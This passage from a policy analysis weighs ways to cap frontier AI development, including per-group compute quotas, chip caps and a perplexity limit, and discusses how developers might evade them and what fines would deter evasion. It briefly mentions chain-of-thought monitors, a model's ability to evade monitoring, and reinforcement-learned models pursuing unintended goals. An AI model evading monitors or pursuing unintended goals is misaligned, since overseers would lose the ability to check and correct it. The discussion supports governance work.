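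In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. A company might come under the law once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States.

One of their reasons is that thresholds for models go out of date. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed FLOP figure covers more and more ordinary models, which is why California's legislators added a minimum cost to SB 1047. AI products also combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on the computing power that runs them, so no single model's training figure describes such a product. Some risks don't come from a model at all, such as an insider sabotaging a company's safety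 systems.

These arguments suit a regulator worried about splitting, because a company's yearly spending doesn't change when it divides a run into four jobs. Recent evidence also favours yearly totals over limits on single runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, many of them far less. The figure comes from the company, and the total for any model depends on the counting rule. But if he is right, a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would have stopped few of those models, while a yearly limit would have counted the experiments behind them as well.

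Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending test, not a quota. The test determines which companies have duties, and they leave open how strict those duties should be. A company just above the threshold could drop below it by moving research into an affiliate or buying it from a contractor, so the test needs the same rules on affiliates and contractors as a quota does.

A cap for each group also penalises mergers. Two independent developers with 10^26 FLOP each lose half their combined quota if they merge. They would look for ways to combine without becoming one group, much as Microsoft did in 2024 when it paid the start-up Inflection to license its models and hired most of its staff, but did not buy the company. Britain's competition authority still classed that deal as a merger, but cleared it. A quota regulator would need a similarly broad definition of a merger. An auction reduces the problem,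 because a merged group keeps the quota that both companies paid for, up to the limit on each buyer.

#### Dividing work by purpose

A group can also split its compute between purposes that count toward the cap and purposes that don't. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still slow AI progress if companies relabelled their work to escape it. The simplest solution is to count all of an AI company's compute, but they would rather exclude some work so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety research and on serving outside users.

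Westover and Sheffield would count the work in doubtful cases, because wrongly counting harmless work is a less serious mistake than missing work that speeds up AI. They suggest removing the exclusions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if officials find the definition too hard to apply. A quota regulator could likewise start with a short list of exclusions and drop any that developers abuse.

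### A cap on registered chips

A cap on the chips a group may own or rent limits its total compute however it divides its runs, because each chip can do only so much arithmetic in a year. The developer can still gain by keeping chips off the register. At the useful speed assumed earlier, every 7,900 H100s that officials miss provide another 10^26 FLOP a year.

A group allowed to hold 100,000 chips because it has many customers can move 8% of them to training and gain a full yearly quota of compute without registering a new company. A chip cap therefore works better as a limit on how fast a group can train than as a substitute for a cap on total FLOP.

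### A cap on how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that depends only on the finished model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss, measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text:

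log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower score is better. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 was about 0.91, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 40% each time, while a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training. At about 0.76, the models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

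Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He gave no first limit or start date, according to Business Standard. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour.

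Such a limit would defeat several kinds of splitting, because a model gets one score even if three affiliates train it in stages or across distant sites. It would also cover gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP quota does not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute because much AI progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

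#### What the score leaves out

Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of four problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture progress after pre-training, especially the step-by-step reasoning that made models far more capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement in the score may mean a large gain in ability.

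The third problem is the most serious for a cap. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

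| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. thezvi observes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI over that period.

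A developer under a perplexity cap would pre-train up to the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan considers this a drawback because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will pursue unintended goals, and he says flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

#### Tricks with the measurement

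A perplexity cap would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on a test than they are, whereas they usually want them to look better. Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. The regulator would therefore need its own secret test text covering many subjects.

The cap's unit matters too, because companies' tokenizers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 on each, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.00. Both total 200 over the file, but a cap that bars models scoring below 0.90 per token would block only the first. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte, which would give the two models the same score. Microsoft could already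 report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text.

A developer could also get around a cap on prediction error by splitting its work among several models. In the routing experiment described earlier, three specialists together had a prediction error 7.7% lower than the best of them alone. If the same held for frontier models, which nobody has tested, three specialists that each had an error of 0.80 would have an error of about 0.74 together. A regulator that prohibited errors below 0.76 would pass all three if it tested them one at a time. It should test the combination that answers users, including any models that the developer runs together on the same token.

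Distillation may create a similar gap, because a student model that learned mainly from another model's solutions could be good at solving problems and still predict ordinary text rather badly. A perplexity cap also doesn't limit how many models a developer trains or how many experiments it runs.

Kaplan would track more than loss, including a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He would add embedded auditors and a waiting period like those in Amodei's proposals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good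 than harm.

Splitting a run would not matter under any of these tests, but they replace a count of FLOP with a judgement about ability. A developer could hold back effort during the test to pass, much as it could spoil its perplexity score.

### Comparing the caps

The table assumes a developer that registers two more companies or divides one large run, and a regulator that otherwise applies the cap correctly.

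| Cap | Gain from two more companies | Gain from dividing a run | Main thing the regulator can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal free quota per licence | 2×10^26 FLOP a year | Affiliates can pool their quotas in one model | Who owns whom |
| Fixed total sold at auction | Only a way round the limit on each buyer | None in the industry's total | The size of the total |
| One total per group | None, if officials link the companies | None within the group | Who owns whom |
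| Registered chips per group | None, if officials link the companies | None | Which chips exist and what they do |
| Perplexity | None | None for one base model, but some for separate specialists | The test |

Developers gain least from splitting when a fixed total of compute is sold at auction, each corporate group has one account, and a limit applies to the compute used across each model's history. The auction removes the reason to create extra companies, and the group account and history limit cover split runs.

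Perplexity would be more useful as a check on that system than as the cap. If a licensee declares 10^26 FLOP and its model predicts text as well as rivals' models trained with 3×10^26, the licensee has either found a better method, which auditors could ask to see, or left some compute out of its declaration.

### How large a fine has to be

None of these caps deters a developer that hides compute, so the regulator also needs penalties. Suppose a developer secretly trains the 3×10^26 FLOP model. It earns $2 billion more than it would have with its lawful model, and the secrecy and lost efficiency cost it $500 million, which leaves a gain of $1.5 billion. If the regulator catches such schemes 30% of the time and the developer keeps the gain, a fine F removes the incentive when

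0.3 × F ≥ $1.5 billion, so F ≥ $5 billion.

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. A company with a 30% chance of paying the maximum would face an expected cost of $300,000 per violation, and California would need to penalize 5,000 separate violations to reach $5 billion. The penalty may be adequate for a late safety report, which saves a company little, but it would be too small to enforce a quota.

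Percentage caps come closer to the $5 billion fine for very large companies. The European AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover reaches $5 billion only if the company's turnover is at least about $167 billion. At the 10% that Iceland's competition regulator wanted for fisheries, a turnover of $50 billion would be enough. A quota law could instead fine developers for each FLOP over the limit. A rate of $2.5 billion per 10^26 FLOP gives the $5 billion fine in the example, and nobody has to argue about how many violations took place.

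The required fine falls quickly as detection improves. The last column of the table is for the case where the regulator also takes away the whole $2 billion, for example because it catches the developer before the model earns anything.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps its earnings | Fine needed if it loses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| 30% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
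| 60% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 75% | $2 billion | None |

Better audits may therefore be more practical than larger fines, especially since many developers could not pay $5 billion. The law should let the regulator collect fines from the whole corporate group. Otherwise, the company that did the training can go bankrupt while its parent keeps the model.

An auction also reduces the gain from evasion. If the developer could have paid $600 million for quota to cover the extra 2×10^26 FLOP, hiding that compute saves at most $600 million, and a $2 billion fine is enough to deter it at a 30% chance of detection. This holds only if the limit on each buyer lets the developer buy that much; under a tighter limit, evasion again brings the larger gain.

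### Deleting models, withdrawing licences and punishing executives

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Deleting a model trained in breach of a quota would take away what the developer broke the law to get. But if the model has already earned half of its $2 billion when the regulator acts, a $4 billion fine is still needed.

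A deletion order also has to cover the model's later checkpoints and any student models the developer distilled from it. The records of model history described earlier would identify them. If the developer has published the weights, deletion achieves nothing. Customers who rely on the model would need time to switch, and the developer would keep earning from it in the meantime.

If the regulator withdraws a licence, the ban should cover the whole group, because a shell company that has finished its work can ignore a ban on itself alone. Officials may hesitate to close their country's leading laboratory, and a developer could count on that, so deducting quota from future years is a more believable threat. If the chance of detection is 30% and a FLOP is worth as much later as now, the deduction must exceed about 3.3 times the excess to deter a developer. For an excess of 2×10^26 FLOP, that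 is about 6.7×10^26 FLOP, or nearly seven years of a 10^26 annual quota. Few developers plan that far ahead, so a regulator would do better to deduct two or three years' quota and collect the rest as a fine.

The threat of prison can deter executives but not companies. Under American law, an executive who wilfully certifies false company accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. A quota law could require a named executive to sign the yearly compute return, including its lists of affiliates, clusters and purchased training data. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the return was false, which gives executives a reason to avoid finding out. The law could reduce this problem by requiring them to describe the checks they made before signing. Personal liability should apply only to knowing falsehoods, since honest estimates of the same run's compute can differ by 40%.

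### A general anti-avoidance clause

Lawyers will find arrangements that no list of attribution rules anticipates. Tax law addresses this with general anti-avoidance clauses, which let officials disregard an arrangement that has no real purpose apart from saving tax. In the United States, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than that saving. Britain's 2013 rule is narrower, covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

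An anti-avoidance rule for compute might let the regulator count computation against a developer's quota if an arrangement kept that computation off the developer's account and had no other substantial purpose. A spin-out that trains a single model and hands it to its former parent would probably fail this test. A failing start-up that sells its last checkpoint would pass, because it needs the money. Two licensees that exchange half-trained models every January would need to show another substantial reason for doing so.

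Companies would object that such a clause leaves them unsure what is lawful. A laboratory about to spend $350 million on a run can't easily plan around the chance that an official will later decide its research partnership was a way to evade the cap. Cautious companies would give up lawful projects, while bolder ones with more lawyers carried on. Fist and colleagues want AI policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious laboratories or creating regulatory powers that governments are likely to misuse. A vague clause could fail on both counts, since officials could use it against a company they disliked.

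The objection is a good reason to keep criminal penalties out of the clause, and to make the regulator publish worked examples and offer the advance rulings suggested earlier for any arrangement a developer is unsure about. Britain also requires its tax authority to ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule, and a similar requirement would offer some protection against misuse.

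American tax law charges a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax when a transaction fails the test, and 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose it. A quota law could make the difference larger. If a spin-out failed the test, a developer that had declared it would have the excess deducted from next year's quota and pay no fine, while one that had concealed it would pay the full penalty for each FLOP.
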